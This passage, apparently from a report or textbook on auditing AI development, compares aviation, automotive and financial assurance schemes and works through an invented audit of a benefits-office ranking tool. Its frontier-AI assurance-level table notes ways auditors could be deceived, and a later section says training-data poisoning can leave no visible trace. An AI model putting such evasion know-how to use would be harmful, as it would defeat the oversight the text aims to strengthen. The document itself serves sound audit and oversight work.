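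A neural network can pass the code-coverage check almost trivially, because processing a single picture may run nearly every line of its code. Passing doesn't show how the network will handle the next picture. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed *learning assurance* for AI that learns from data. It means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is enough confidence that the system meets its requirements and can handle situations it hasn't seen.

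Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway and shows pilots whether they are lined up with it. The process would go roughly like this:

1. **Define the operating conditions.** The manufacturer specifies the runways, weather, light and distances for which the system is meant, and derives requirements for the model and for its data. If the system is meant to work at dusk, both the data and the tests have to include dusk.
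2. **Prepare the data.** The team collects and labels pictures and checks whether they are accurate and represent all the conditions from the first step. It keeps the training, validation and test pictures apart. If only 40 of 100,000 pictures show a snow-covered runway, the team has to collect more or exclude snow from the approved conditions.
3. **Plan the learning.** Before training, the team chooses the type of model, the measures of success and the method for selecting the best candidate, and records its reasons.
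4. **Train the model,** and compare candidates on the validation pictures.
5. **Verify the trained model.** The team measures performance on the test pictures and examines whether small disturbances, such as a raindrop on the lens, change the answer.
6. **Convert the model for the aircraft.** Engineers may have to compress the model to fit the onboard computer, and must check that this hasn't changed its behaviour in ways that matter.
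7. **Verify the converted model** on the aircraft's hardware and then as part of the whole system, against the original requirements.
8. **Check the data and the learning again, independently.** Someone confirms that the data was suitable at each stage and that the team verified each step.

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with design going down one side and testing going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, so EASA calls the combined process W-shaped. The conventional rules still apply to ordinary code around the model, and much of the evidence for the converted model also comes from conventional software tests.

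The biggest addition is that data gets the same scrutiny as requirements and code. In a 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on its quality and representativeness. It also asks for a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment, which many AI standards lack. The evidence has to reflect, for example, that a wrong runway position matters more at 50 metres above the ground than at 1,000.

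Learning assurance can't show that a model is as reliable as the most critical parts of an aircraft. If the runway model makes no serious error on 10,000 independent test pictures, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million pictures without a serious error. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours, and no test set is large enough to show that. So a manufacturer has to limit what the model can do, for example by letting pilots check it against a conventional instrument.

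EASA's human factors objectives depend on how much the AI does. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team and may share tasks. The manufacturer should design explanations that pilots can understand and that appear when pilots need them. During a landing, an explanation may be a single symbol. The system should also help pilots keep track of the situation, make mistakes less likely, and help people notice and correct any that occur. Level 2 adds objectives on how the person and the AI communicate and divide the work.

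Slides on EASA's latest proposal show that the agency moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its human factors objectives. This is probably an improvement, because aviation has a long tradition of observing trained pilots in simulators. Over-reliance can therefore be observed in a test, whereas an ethics review might have accepted a short written account of it.

Civil aviation falls under the AI Act only indirectly. Since 27 July 2026, EU law has required the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. EASA's rule-making plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases this work on the agency's earlier guidance for Level 1 and Level 2.

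EASA published its first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA also wants to leave room for "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to write this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. A manufacturer that cites "EASA learning assurance" may therefore mean that it followed the guidance or that the agency approved its system. An auditor needs to see the approval to tell which.

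EASA has also proposed a third issue of its guidance, which extends to reinforcement learning (where a model learns by trial and error) and to Level 3, "advanced automation". At Level 3, the person may be far away or absent during the operation. The simulator tests that make aviation's evidence strong will be harder to apply, because there may be no pilot to observe.

### How the car industry rates its suppliers

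Carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers and want to know how those suppliers work. Many use Automotive SPICE, a method for rating development processes that the German automotive industry association VDA maintains. It doesn't rate the cars themselves, and it isn't a legal approval. Version 4.0, released as VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023), added four engineering processes for machine learning and a supporting process for its data. The last column of the table shows what an assessor might look for at a supplier developing an automatic brake that recognises pedestrians.

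| Process | The supplier's task | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements analysis (MLE.1) | Specify what the model must do and what data it needs | A requirement to recognise wheelchair users, and a matching one for the data |
| Architecture (MLE.2) | Choose the model's structure, settings and connections to other software | Limits on memory and computing time that suit the car's computer |
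| Training (MLE.3) | Plan the training and validation, then train the model | Conditions for stopping the training, set before it began |
| Model testing (MLE.4) | Test the trained model, then the version that will run in the car | Test pictures that played no part in training; a second test after compression |
| Data management (SUP.11) | Collect, label, process and check the data | Rules for label quality, and checks for groups that the data under-represents |

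The assessor interviews the team, examines its documents and records, and judges how far the team achieved each process's purpose. The four possible ratings are "not" achieved (up to 15 per cent), "partially" (up to 50), "largely" (up to 85) and "fully" (above 85). The percentages are the assessor's judgements rather than direct measurements.

These ratings determine a capability level from 0 to 5 for each process. Level 1 requires at least "largely" for doing the work. Level 2 requires "fully" for the work, and at least "largely" for planning and managing it and for controlling the resulting documents. At level 3, the whole organisation has a standard process that projects adapt. Levels 4 and 5 involve controlling the process with statistics and improving it systematically.

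Suppose the supplier tested its trained model thoroughly but never tested the compressed version that runs in the car. The assessor might rate the work on model testing as "largely" achieved. The process then stays at level 1, however well the supplier planned it, and a carmaker that demands level 2 will want the missing test done. This is a strength of the method, because good paperwork can't make up for missing work. Level 1 is a low standard, though, since a supplier can reach it with a little over half of what the process requires.

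Automotive SPICE gives no overall grade, so a supplier's claim that "We are at level 3" means little without a list of the processes assessed. The overview in UL Solutions' *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide* (2024) distinguishes a basic scope from optional parts. A supplier might therefore have an excellent rating for ordinary software even though nobody examined how it trained its model.

The version of the model used in an assessment also matters. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026) is a preview of version 4.1, dated 16 April 2026. In draft guidelines from March 2026, VDA QMC (2026) gives assessors rating rules for every process, including those for machine learning, and hopes to make results more comparable. Until assessors have more experience with the new processes, a carmaker should be cautious about comparing suppliers rated by different assessors.

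Automotive SPICE contains little on human-centric principles. The "affected parties" it often refers to are mainly people who need a project's information to do their work, such as the team that integrates the model, and don't include pedestrians. The most relevant part is its validation process, in which the supplier shows that the finished product does what its users expect in real surroundings. If a carmaker orders a camera that watches drivers and reports them to their insurer, the supplier could reach level 5 while building it, because Automotive SPICE doesn't cover whether a product should be built.

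### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Object examined | Examiner | Evidence taken | Treatment of human-centric requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's management system | A certifier that the organisation pays | Policies, records, interviews and a sample of projects | The organisation must assess effects on people, but decides which effects are acceptable |
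| EU AI Act | A particular high-risk system and the provider's quality management | Usually the provider; in some cases a notified body | Technical file and test reports; a notified body can also see the data and visit the premises | People must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system; no required success rate |
| Aviation's learning assurance | A particular system, including its data and training, for defined conditions | The aviation authority, based on the manufacturer's evidence | Data checks, tests of the model before and after conversion, and human factors evaluations | Detailed objectives for pilots and other users; little on people who don't use the system |
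| Automotive SPICE rating | A supplier's processes, usually on one project | A trained assessor, often for the carmaker | Interviews, documents and records | Mostly left to the customer's requirements |

Aviation's scheme gives the best evidence about human control because it defines the conditions of use and has a tradition of observing users at work. It would suit the benefits office's caseworkers fairly well but would help claimants less, because they never operate the tool. The AI Act protects claimants' rights but leaves the supplier to judge its own work.

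Rather than accept the weaker check, the office can require in the purchase contract that the supplier hand over its notes from the three Annex VI checks and that an outside auditor run a trial with deliberately wrong rankings before the tool goes into use. If the supplier offers a certificate instead, the office can ask for the full assessment report and look for the tool's name and version. If the report includes neither, the certifier may never have seen the tool.

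## Combining the evidence into an audit conclusion

By the end, an auditor of the benefits tool might have the supplier's design documents, a year of screen logs, notes from 20 interviews and the results of a trial with wrong rankings. These seldom all support the same conclusion. The auditor has to decide what to believe, how confident to be, and how to word the result so that readers don't think it shows more than it does. Financial auditors have dealt with these problems for much longer than AI auditors, so most of the rules come from financial auditing.

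### When documents and people disagree

Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company itself. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get second-hand, and an original is more reliable than a copy. Under *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), from the British regulator, the FRC, written evidence is also more reliable than spoken evidence, so minutes taken at a meeting count for more than a later spoken account of it.

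The FRC warns that these rankings have important exceptions, such as when an outside source doesn't know the facts. More evidence of the same kind adds little. Ten supplier memos that repeat an assertion are barely stronger evidence than one, but a memo and a log entry that agree are stronger than either alone. PCAOB staff have also warned that the more relevant information may not be the most reliable, according to CFO Dive's *How well is the opinion of your company’s performance supported*.

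Suppose the supplier's file contains minutes of a workshop on 14 March, at which "claimant representatives" discussed whether a tool should rank claims at all. The local association of disabled claimants tells the auditor that nobody consulted claimants. The minutes are a written record made at the time, which favours the supplier. But the supplier wrote them and benefits from them, and the claimants are outsiders who know whether anyone consulted them. Ranking the evidence by reliability doesn't settle the dispute, so the auditor has to investigate. The PCAOB requires this whenever two sources conflict, and the auditor must also consider what the conflict means for the rest of the audit.

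Both sides may be telling the truth, since the representatives could have been employees of a national charity whom the local association has never met. The auditor should ask for the attendance list, contact the people on it without going through the supplier, and look for records kept for another purpose, such as travel expenses.

The *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which the international auditing standards board (IAASB) wrote for auditors of sustainability reports, gives a good example of such a check. Managers at a food manufacturer said emissions had fallen because production fell during a lockdown. But the company made tinned and dried food, which people would probably buy more of in a lockdown, so the auditors looked at the sales records. Sales had risen, and the auditors went back to the managers with more questions.

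If the people on the attendance list confirm the minutes, the supplier did consult someone, though perhaps not the right people. If they remember a demonstration of a finished product, the minutes prove that a meeting took place, but not that anyone was consulted. If none of them has heard of the workshop, somebody probably invented it, because eight claimants are unlikely to all forget a two-hour meeting from 18 months ago. The auditor then can't rely on anything else written by whoever invented it without checking it. If the supplier refuses to name the participants, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence and report that the consultation is unconfirmed.

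IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires auditors who conclude in the supplier's favor to record how they dealt with the claimants' evidence. It is the general standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

No audit removes all doubt, and the IAASB distinguishes two levels of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "The office met the criteria in all material respects." *Material* means important enough to influence the people who rely on the report. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the office failed to meet the criteria.

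At the benefits office, limited assurance might involve interviewing team leaders, reading the oversight policy, and comparing how often each team changes the tool's rankings. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also sample files and run the trial. Even with limited assurance, an auditor who finds a warning sign, such as a team that hasn't changed a single ranking in six months, has to investigate until they can tell whether something is wrong.

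Limited assurance can range from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The report therefore has to describe the work done, and a reader should look at that description before the conclusion. One report can combine both levels, for example reasonable assurance on last year's decisions and limited assurance on how the supplier planned the tool. Suitable criteria and obtainable evidence are preconditions for either level, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), so choosing limited assurance doesn't make a vague promise auditable.

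*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a finer scale for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could expose | What it could miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model from outside, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
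| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Sophisticated deception by several parties | Several million dollars a year |
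| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They concede that some professions wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more audits.

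The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in later in 2026 have some of the access that AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also requires auditors to repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

The scale is for safety and security, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits tool. An auditor who has only the supplier's account of how it trained the tool is near the bottom of the scale, however good the paperwork looks.

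### The four forms of opinion

An auditor who has enough evidence and finds nothing materially wrong gives an *unqualified* opinion. Otherwise, the form of the opinion depends on what went wrong and how widespread the effects are.

| | The effects are material but contained | The effects are material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found a failure | *Qualified* opinion: the organisation met the criteria "except for" this failure | *Adverse* opinion: the organisation did not meet the criteria |
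| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | *Qualified* opinion: the organisation met the criteria "except for" possible failures in the part the auditor couldn't check | *Disclaimer*: the auditor gives no opinion |

Under ISAE 3000, effects are *pervasive* if they aren't confined to particular parts of what the auditor examined, or if they are confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of it. The auditor has to judge whether this is the case. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) provides model reports for all three kinds of modified conclusion.

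Suppose the benefits office has lost its screen logs for August. The auditor would first look for another way to check that month, because a missing record doesn't matter if other evidence is good enough. If there is no other way, the auditor could give a qualified opinion that excludes August. If the office has lost most of its records for the year, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

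An office with something to hide might prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion, because an auditor's inability to form a view sounds better than a finding that the promise was false. The IAASB makes hiding a failure this way harder by requiring an auditor who lacks evidence but knows of a material failure to describe both the lack of evidence and the failure in the report.

### The criterion audit

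*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* attempts to bring this discipline to algorithms. In its *criterion audit*, a trained and accredited outsider checks a system against public criteria that come from a law or a standard. The auditor learns how the system works, reviews the evidence the company submits, and then verifies it, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation. The published report has to show whether the system met each criterion, and the system gets a certificate with the outcome.

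The framework's worked example is New York City's law on hiring software, which took effect in July 2023. The law requires an independent bias audit that includes, at a minimum, a set of impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The framework has eight criteria for this calculation, such as which data the company used and what it counted as being selected. Because a ratio alone can mislead, the framework adds three criteria on who in the company is accountable for bias and three on whether the company assessed the risks.

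Auditors working on different parts of the audit are supposed to share what they find. For example, the risk assessment might show that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of the tool's results. The auditor who checks the ratios should then ask whether they account for page position, because a tool could list equal shares of men and women but put most of the women on page two.

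Failing any one criterion means failing the whole audit, much as the weakest item determines the grade in Kim and colleagues' maturity matrix. A financial auditor could instead issue a qualified opinion, which states that the accounts are fairly presented "except for" a specified problem.

The framework comes from staff at BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, but they acknowledge its weaknesses. Little stops a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, so a strict audit firm risks losing business. AI auditing also has no agreed set of outcomes like the four opinions in financial auditing, and readers may not know what a "pass" means. New York's law doesn't require a pass, so an employer can publish a very poor ratio and still comply.

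### Claim, argument and evidence

A list of results doesn't explain why they add up to a conclusion. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail use an *assurance case* for this, called a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The writer breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something an auditor can inspect. One branch of the case for the benefits tool might look like this:

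- **Claim:** Caseworkers judge low-ranked claims for themselves.
- **Argument:** A caseworker who writes down a reason before seeing the rank can't have copied it from the tool.
- **Evidence:** The screen logs show that caseworkers wrote their reasons first.

Even if this evidence is perfect, it does not prove the conclusion, because a caseworker could type the same phrase every time, look at the rank and accept it. An auditor who sees the argument written down can spot this possibility before collecting any evidence and add a test that would reveal it, such as the trial with wrong rankings.

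Companies usually write their own assurance cases, and people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe. An auditor should therefore look hardest for objections that the case leaves out. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify most or all of a company's safety case.

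### Testing whether caseworkers look at the file first

In at least 95 per cent of claims in the bottom fifth of the queue, the benefits office's caseworkers must open the file and write a reason before they see the tool's rank. The auditor draws 59 of last year's 4,000 bottom-fifth claims at random, checks the time stamps, and finds that the caseworker followed the rule in all 59.

If caseworkers had broken the rule in 5 per cent of claims, each claim drawn would have a 95 per cent chance of being compliant. The chance that all 59 were compliant would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048, and it would be even lower with a higher breach rate. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below about 5 per cent.

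If the auditor had found one breach, the upper limit would have risen to about 7.8 per cent. Caseworkers would still have followed the rule in 58 of 59 claims, but the sample would be too small to show whether the office had met the criterion. The auditor would need a sample of 93 claims, with still only one breach, to bring the limit back to 5 per cent.

The auditor has to choose between these plans before the draw. An auditor who draws 59 claims, finds a breach and then draws another 34 gives the office a second chance to pass. An office with a true breach rate of 5 per cent would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time, instead of about 5. With the smaller sample, good offices will also often fail. Even if the true rate is only 2 per cent, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one breach among 59 claims.

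This arithmetic works only for a random draw from a complete list. Auditors may also pick files that look suspicious, which is often a better way to find problems, but the PCAOB doesn't let them project the results onto the other files. If all the time stamps are in one database, a program can check all 4,000 claims, so the auditor doesn't need a sample for this part.

Even checking all 4,000 claims couldn't show whether the caseworkers really used their judgement, so the auditor reads the 59 reasons. In 41 of them, the caseworker mentions something specific, such as the date of an operation. The other 18 all read "no urgent indicators", which may be right, since most claims at the back of the queue aren't urgent. But in 11 of the 18, the caseworker closed the file within ten seconds, which is too short to read a medical report. If the sample is typical, caseworkers did this with between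 430 and 1,200 of the 4,000 claims.

### The verdict on the benefits tool

The table adds invented results for the other criteria, including those from the trial described earlier.

| Criterion | What the auditor found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A caseworker decides every claim | All 20,000 decisions have a named caseworker; the software blocked the auditor's attempts to issue one without | Met |
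| The caseworker forms a view before seeing the tool's | No breach in 59 claims, but 18 identical reasons | Met as written |
| Caseworkers catch wrong rankings | They corrected 66 of 120 wrong rankings (55%) and changed 6 of 120 correct ones (5%) | Not met |
| Disagreeing with the tool costs the caseworker nothing | A change takes 40 seconds longer than accepting the rank; the appraisal rules don't mention changes, but 9 of 12 caseworkers say their appraisals do | Not met |
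| The office can manage without the tool | Two drills in the year; in the one the auditor watched, the team leader switched the tool off in 35 minutes | Met |

On the fourth criterion, the documents again conflict with what people said. The auditor asks for the monthly reports that team leaders receive and finds a column showing how often each caseworker changes a ranking. The column alone wouldn't prove that anyone was marked down for changing rankings, but together with nine similar accounts from private interviews, it outweighs the written rules.

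The office met three criteria out of five, which might seem to call for a qualified opinion. But that opinion would read: "The caseworker keeps the final say, except that caseworkers miss almost half of the tool's serious mistakes and their managers discourage them from disagreeing with it." Not much of the promise is left after the exceptions. The failures also seem to be connected, since people under pressure to agree have little reason to spend more than ten seconds on a file. The effects are pervasive, and the opinion should be adverse:

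> In our opinion, the statement that "the caseworker keeps the final say" was not true of version 3.2 of the ranking tool, as the office used it during the past year.

Before issuing the report, the auditor goes through the facts with the office, as METI requires, but the office has no say in the opinion. For example, if the office showed that the testers had mislabelled one of the claims in the trial, the auditor would correct the figure.

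Suppose the office then moves the medical report to the first page, and caseworkers catch 106 of 120 wrong rankings (88 per cent) in a new trial. The true rate is probably above 81 per cent, so the office now meets the third criterion. If team leaders still get the column on changed rankings and use it in appraisals, the opinion becomes qualified, because caseworkers keep the final say but using it can count against them. The office's board can respond by removing the column.

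The auditor should also state in the report when the opinion expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to expire automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. For the benefits tool, the opinion could expire when the supplier adds a data source or changes the screen, or when the office raises the number of claims each caseworker must handle.

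### Can an auditor give an opinion on a value?

Some people would limit auditors to the agreed criteria. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 explains that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. Two evaluators could reach different verdicts on customer satisfaction at the same shop if one counted complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and the other counted repeat purchases within three months. Dignity is much harder to assess, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the benefits tool respects it without either having made a mistake. Nobody gave them the authority to decide this for claimants.

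The opposing view is that auditors make value judgements all the time. The IAASB gives the example of a mining company that has just opened a copper mine in a fragile ecosystem, close to an indigenous community. The company leaves the mine out of its sustainability report because the mine is tiny compared with its others. The auditor, who has no formula to apply, decides that the effects on nature and the community matter to readers anyway, and asks the company to report them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also seeks assurance that algorithms "uphold human values", and calls for auditors with expertise in ethics who can judge whether a company's reasons for its choices are good enough. An auditor who stays silent about values may also help a client to advertise a narrow audit as proof that its AI is human-centric.

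The mining example shows that auditors need both criteria and the judgement to apply them. The company had said it followed a reporting framework that required it to disclose its effects on society and the environment, and without that commitment the auditor would have had only a personal opinion about mining.

An auditor can still reject the criteria a client proposes. Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria must be complete as well as relevant, reliable, neutral and understandable. The office's five criteria are reasonably complete for the statement "The caseworker keeps the final say" but too narrow for "This tool is human-centric", so the auditor should refuse to give an opinion on the second. If the office wants an opinion on a broader statement, it needs more criteria, such as whether claimants can find out that a tool ranked them and challenge the result. Claimants should help write these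 criteria.

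## Whether auditing the development process leads to better systems

An adverse opinion on the benefits tool helps claimants only if the office then changes something. Similarly, the wider case for auditing development depends on whether teams whose work can pass an audit build systems that treat people better. Some statistical evidence from ordinary software suggests that they do. For AI, the research consists of a few case studies and many studies of one law, and none of it shows whether the audited systems improved.

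### The argument in four premises

The argument from a good process to a good system runs as follows:

1. The criteria capture what matters to the people the system affects.
2. The evidence reflects what the developers did.
3. What the developers did shapes how the system behaves.
4. The system keeps behaving that way after release.

If an auditor were 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and the premises were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 66 per cent. If one of them failed, the system might still be good, but the audit would no longer be a reason to think so.

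People tend to choose audit criteria that are easy to measure, and the measure can miss the harm. Under New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, auditors of tools that score candidates compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio, which divides one group's share by the other's, is 1.0, so the audit shows no disparity. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers, and all ten are men, the audit won't have detected the problem.

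An auditor can answer this objection with better criteria, found by asking recruiters how they use the scores, as in the earlier example of women listed on page two. The objection therefore applies to audits with bad criteria, but it also shows how much an audit depends on who writes the criteria.

Auditors, like certifiers, have a reason to be lenient when the client chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent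 less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

False evidence is a danger, but an organisation can greatly reduce it through the way it hires and checks auditors. These safeguards are harder to apply to AI development, because a second auditor can remeasure a chimney's emissions but can't repeat a conversation held with claimants two years ago.

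Well-run companies may have both good records and good products without the records improving the products. If so, an audit that pushes a badly run company into keeping the same records will improve its records but not its products. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer in general, so it is better to consider each development step separately.

 Keeping test data away from the people who choose the model directly prevents an inflated score. Holding an ethics workshop may prevent nothing.

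Some faults are also much easier to find in the process than in the product. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that an attack on the training data can leave no visible sign in the finished model, so somebody has to examine the data and where it came from. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where regulators oversee the whole design process because inspecting the final result isn't enough to tell whether it is safe.

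AI products change quickly after release. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose makers replaced the underlying model and then added images in less than a year. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, which used a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this.

A process audit has an advantage over a product test because a team's habits may outlast any version of its product. If the supplier of the benefits tool checked for drift every month last year, it will probably do so next year. The Netherlands Court of Audit called for continuous monitoring of government algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), and an auditor can check whether an agency does this. But habits lapse when staff leave or budgets shrink, so the auditor has to repeat the audit.

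### AstraZeneca's audit of its own principles

The drug company AstraZeneca published five principles for data and AI in November 2020. One was to be "human-centric and socially beneficial", which included human oversight of AI systems and respect for dignity and autonomy. A year later, an outside firm audited how far the company had adopted the principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people.

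The auditors looked at the company's general rules and then at selected projects, using interviews and sample documents. They didn't test any AI models. The company had over 76,000 employees, and the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, a little more than one person's working year.

The audit had an effect before it began. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas set up procedures so they could show that they followed the principles. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal. One said they had to remind the team that the aim was "to do the right thing".

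The auditors had to rely on the business to pick the projects, because AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems. Staff also disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager said the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical methods. AstraZeneca responded by listing examples instead of writing a strict definition. For instance, the rules cover an automated test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test.

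Systems bought from other companies were harder to audit. An employee who was asked about one system's training data said the company had no access to it and that requests to the partner had failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only the systems it builds itself, it may outsource its most sensitive projects.

This is decent evidence that an approaching audit changes what managers do, but not that it changes AstraZeneca's AI, because Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any system behaved differently afterwards. They conclude that an audit without technical tests can't verify claims about how self-learning systems affect people over time. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate through a studentship, which is a reason for some caution about the study's favourable findings, but hardly about its conclusion on the limits of audits.

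### The Dutch review of nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined particular algorithms, whereas AstraZeneca's auditors examined theirs only through documents and interviews. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that the Court used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written one the year before.

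The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. One of the three partly automates decisions about whether people are medically fit to drive, so even an algorithm with serious consequences could pass.

Most of the failures were failures to check. The police used an algorithm to forecast where and when incidents were likely, but didn't check it for bias. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased, but it means the police had no good grounds for saying they weren't. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced work on its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what, and couldn't verify for itself that the algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm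 and its data.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on repairs. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to contradict that promise. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

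Later reports cover the Dutch government as a whole, not the same nine algorithms. In July 2024, the country's privacy authority warned that agencies still widely used algorithms that discriminate (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). That October, the Court of Audit called the government's use of AI unregulated and open to risk (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). The Court counted 433 AI systems that government organisations were using or trying out, only about 5 per cent of which were in the public register of algorithms.

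That is disappointing two years after a critical audit, but it doesn't show that the audit failed. Agencies had adopted a lot of new AI in the meantime, and nobody knows how they would have managed it without the Court's criticism.

The Court's criteria are also incomplete. Version 2.0 of its framework (2024) covers human autonomy, fairness, prevention of harm and transparency. In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) call it very detailed but note that it doesn't address AI's effect on human rights in general.

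### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a product audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit is narrow, based on the impact ratios described earlier, and has no pass mark.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision either, so two published ratios may measure different things.

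For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It is unclear whether most of the other employers were breaking the law or hardly any were, because the law applies only if the tool is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions, and each employer judges whether its own tool meets that test. Of 26 employers that answered an email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

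The published results looked suspiciously good. US regulators often use a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

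Employers had a financial reason to do this. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered all 116 audits they could find, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. Many of the audits were missing data on sex or race, which applicants often don't state. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women advance, so that the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 600 applicants leave the question about sex blank, and 120 of them advance. If all 600 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change whether a result passed the 0.8 test.

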